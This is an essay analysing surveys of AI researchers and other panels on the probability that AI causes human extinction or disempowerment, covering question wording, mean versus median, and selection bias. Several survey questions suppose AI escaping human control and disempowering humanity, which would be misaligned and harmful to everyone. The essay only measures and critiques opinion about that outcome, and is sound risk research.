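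The mean has also been less stable than the median. It fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The drop in the mean is about 20 times the standard error of the 2023 figure. Answers to two more direct questions make it less likely that researchers had learned something reassuring in the fourteen months between the surveys. The mean probability that future AI advances would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023. For extinction or disempowerment through loss of control over AI, the mean went from 20.5% to 19.4%. If researchers had become much less worried, these answers should have fallen too, although only about 150 people answered each question in 2022, so a change of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

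### Four wordings and the 38% to 51%

Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect, if HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
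| Inability to control AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

"Between 38% and 51%" is a fair summary of researchers' opinions, and better than choosing one end of the range. The claim that more than half of researchers see at least a 10% risk is true for only one of the four wordings.

The answers are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. Yet the group asked specifically about loss of control gave a mean 3.2 points higher than the group asked about AI advances in general. With standard deviations of 23 and 26 points, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large in the wrong direction. A likely explanation is that mentioning a specific cause makes the outcome easier to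 imagine.

No respondent saw both versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. The contradiction appears only in the averages, which makes it useful evidence of shared error. The best-supported probability for the broad question must be at least as high as for the narrow one, so at least one of the two means is off by 1.6 points or more, give or take sampling error. Surveying more people would measure the contradiction more precisely but wouldn't remove it.

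The discrepancy between the first two rows is larger. The five-outcome question assumes that HLMI exists and covers every kind of extremely bad effect, so its mean should be higher than the mean for extinction or disempowerment without that assumption. But it is 9%, compared with 16.2%, even though the people asked about extinction or disempowerment were a random half of those who answered the five-outcome question. Some respondents may not regard permanent disempowerment as extremely bad. The format could also explain the gap, because someone who has to divide 100% among five options has less to give to each than someone who answers about a single event.

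### A mean three times the median

For the broadest extinction question, the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The two differ because the field was split. A slight majority (53%) considered the risk small, giving less than 10%, so they can't have contributed much to the mean. If they averaged 3%, the other 47% must have averaged about 31%.

Neither 5% nor 16.2% shows that. The choice between them also matters far more than sampling error, since they are 11 points apart and the standard error of the mean is about 0.6 points. Journalists can therefore report either a low or a high number from the same results.

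Anyone using the answers as a forecast has to decide how seriously to take the minority. If some of them understand a danger that most of their colleagues have missed, the median discards what they know. If they have all been persuaded by the same mistaken argument, the mean carries over much of their error. The percentages can't show which is true. A reader who has no view on this should quote both the median and the mean, along with the share of respondents who gave at least 10% (47%).

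### AI Impacts' replies to its critics

Critics of ESPAI often suspect that people worried about AI were more likely to answer. AI Impacts gives several good reasons to doubt that this explains the results.

The most persuasive evidence against selection bias comes from respondents who had barely considered the subject. The survey asked how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The two lowest options were "very little" ("I can't remember thinking about this") and "a little", which meant having discussed it a few times. Respondents who chose either option gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. People who had given the topic so little thought are unlikely to have joined the survey because they were worried about it.

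AI Impacts also tested whether its reputation attracted sympathisers. In 2022, Katja Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its warnings about AI. Before reminders, each combination had a response rate of 8% or 9%. She points out that this wasn't a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the invitation. In 2023, people in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, but those who replied gave the same median probability of extinction as academics, 5%.

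Finally, AI Impacts points to the medians in the table above, three of which are 5% and one 10%. It reasons that if the median researcher gives at least 5% on the question with a 100-year limit, the figure for all time must be at least 5% too. This is sound for the typical opinion. But the medians make the answers look more consistent than they are, because people favour round numbers like 5% and 10%, and the four means range from 9% to 19.4%.

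These replies address who answered, but they can't show whether the whole field is wrong, because each compares some AI researchers with other AI researchers. If everyone in the field had absorbed the same exaggerated fear or the same false confidence, people in industry and academia would probably still give similar answers, and so would people who saw different logos.

The survey is weaker as a forecast because 5% was a typical answer from researchers who had hardly considered the question. For many of them, it may just mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Those who had thought about the question a lot gave a median of 9%, though some of them may have thought about it because they were already worried.

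One criticism that AI Impacts discusses concerns shared error. In a 2023 study of existential risk, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about the chance of extinction from AI in two ways. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of graduates asked for a percentage. If ESPAI respondents respond similarly, their 5% could depend heavily on the question's format.

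AI Impacts replies that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. It adds that many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which can hardly be attempts to express a tiny number. It also notes that only one study has found the effect, and that the lower answers aren't necessarily more reliable.

These arguments are reasonable and make rounding an unlikely explanation, but many respondents may still have no settled number in mind until someone asks, and then construct one from whatever scale they are given. AI researchers are more used to numbers than the average graduate, so the scale may influence their answers much less. A future ESPAI could test this by randomly giving half of the respondents the "1 in X" format, as it already varies the wording of the extinction question.

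### Is anyone in AI worried?

AI Impacts is right that the survey refutes the idea that nobody in AI worries about existential risk, and almost no objection to the sample would change that. About 1,030 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Even if everyone who didn't reply had given it zero, those respondents would still be about one in 18 of the researchers contacted.

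Correlation doesn't affect this claim because it is about what researchers believe. If all 1,030 had taken their opinion from a single open letter, they would still hold it. Other answers are consistent with the claim. In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had, up from 49% in 2016, and 54% considered it at least a "very important" problem that advanced AI might do exactly what we ask for rather than what we want.

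However, 55% of respondents said that concerns about future risks from AI come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher can consistently believe that most of the public's fears are misinformed and still give disaster a 10% chance.

AI Impacts also argues that if nobody in the field were worried, the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured, and that the survey takes this reason away. The survey does remove that reassurance, but unanimous calm would have been weaker evidence of safety than AI Impacts suggests, because researchers who share evidence and assumptions could also share a false sense of security. For the same reason, the worry that the survey found doesn't establish that the danger is real. It is a good reason to examine the arguments more closely, as AI Impacts recommends.

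### What other panels say

Other groups have given very different answers to similar questions. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting tournament, run by Karger's team, in which the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100, from any cause, not only AI. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the ESPAI median.

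A month later, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience of a book talk at Harvard University a version of ESPAI's broadest extinction question, as reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The speaker was Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who co-wrote the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the talk, the median answer beforehand was in the 40% to 60% range.

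| Panel | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| General existential risk experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
| ESPAI respondents, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 5% |
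| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience, March 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40% to 60% |

These numbers aren't directly comparable. Disempowerment covers more than extinction, and several of the safety leaders commented that disempowerment wouldn't necessarily be a catastrophe. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The Harvard question was conditional on nobody doing much to restrain AI companies. AI also advanced a lot between 2022 and 2026, so the best-supported probability may have changed.

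The cleanest comparison is within the tournament, where everyone answered the same question at the same time. The AI experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, which differ by a factor of about eight in odds. Whatever the best-supported probability is, at least one of the medians must be off by a factor of about 2.8 or more in odds. Chance could explain some of the gap, because the AI experts were a small group and the 95% interval for their median ran from 0.49% to 10%. That interval barely overlaps with the one for the 88 superforecasters, which ran from 0.10% to 0.75%.

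A bigger survey of either group could not have revealed this, because with enough respondents the two panels' averages approach θ + b₁ and θ + b₂, where θ is the true value and b₁ and b₂ are the panels' shared errors. As with two wordings of one question, the gap between the averages measures how much those errors differ, but it doesn't show which panel is closer to the truth or reveal any error common to both. Still, surveying a few dozen people with a different background can reveal more about how reliable the ESPAI figures are than adding thousands of respondents from the same six venues.

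There are arguments for and against trusting each group. Superforecasters have the best record on questions that resolve within a few years, but as Todd found, they underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did. AI researchers know the technology, but most have thought little about its long-run effects. The safety leaders have thought about those effects a great deal, but people who consider the risk negligible are unlikely to build a career on reducing it or to be invited to a meeting of safety leaders. Averaging the panels' medians wouldn't solve the problem, because safety leaders give higher estimates than superforecasters, and the result would depend on how many panels of each someone chose to include.

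Surveys of the same field can produce different estimates. In a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2%. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which also surveyed researchers who had published at those two conferences, found a median of 5% in both 2016 and 2022.

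The Harvard survey also recorded how a shared influence changed people's answers. After a 13-minute talk, a 35-minute conversation in which Greg Kestin raised counterarguments, and 13 minutes of audience questions, the median rose to the 60% to 80% range and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. Among those who had heard only a little about the subject before, 60% raised their answer and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their answer and none raised it.

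The best-supported probability can't have changed during that hour, because it depends on all of today's evidence, not just the parts an audience has heard. The whole six-point shift was therefore a change in the group's error, which shrank if the arguments were good and the audience had underestimated the risk, and grew otherwise. Kestin and Soares also mention that some people may have felt social pressure to give a higher answer after the talk. This one event moved the average by about ten times the standard error of ESPAI's mean for the same outcome. Researchers who have read the same influential paper or letter could easily have moved together by a similar amount.

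A more recent survey suggests that opinion among researchers may be changing too. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 27% chose the current speed and 38% preferred faster progress. The questions differ, and stopping wasn't an option in 2023, so the two results don't show how much opinion has changed. Neither result is an estimate of risk, since someone who gives disaster a 2% chance might want to slow down, while someone who gives it 20% might think that a slowdown would only help less careful developers.

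### Confusing probabilities with shares of people

People often misread the median probability of 5% as "5% of researchers believe AI will cause a disaster". Two fields of 100 researchers each could have the same mean of 5% while holding different views. In the first, everyone gives disaster a 5% chance, so nobody expects one but everybody sees a risk that most industries would consider intolerable. In the second, five people are certain of disaster and the other 95 think there is nothing to worry about because they give it no chance.

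In the ESPAI results, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. A reader who hears instead that 5% of researchers are worried will assume that the other 95% are not, and may dismiss the concern as a fringe opinion.

The Forecasting Research Institute made the opposite mistake with a question for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Panellists predicted what share of the panel would vote for each of several scenarios as the best description of how AI had progressed. A vote is a practical way to settle the question because the scenarios are too loosely defined for anyone to look up the answer. The institute first reported the predicted shares as the probabilities experts gave to the scenarios, and later corrected this.

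The vote share a panellist predicts for a scenario can equal the probability they give it, but it doesn't have to. A panellist who gives a scenario a 30% chance and expects a unanimous vote either way should expect an average share of 30%. Another panellist might also write 30% while being certain that the outcome will fall between two scenarios, because they expect 30% of the panel to label it as one and 70% as the other.

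Mistaken votes also pull the predicted shares towards the middle. Suppose there are two scenarios, and a panellist gives the first a 10% chance but expects 20% of voters to choose the wrong one whichever occurs. The share they should predict for the first scenario is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20%, or 26%. Reporting this share as a probability would make the scenario seem more than twice as likely as the panellist believes. Adding panellists wouldn't correct the error, since anyone who expects the same rate of mistakes would also have their estimate pulled towards the middle.
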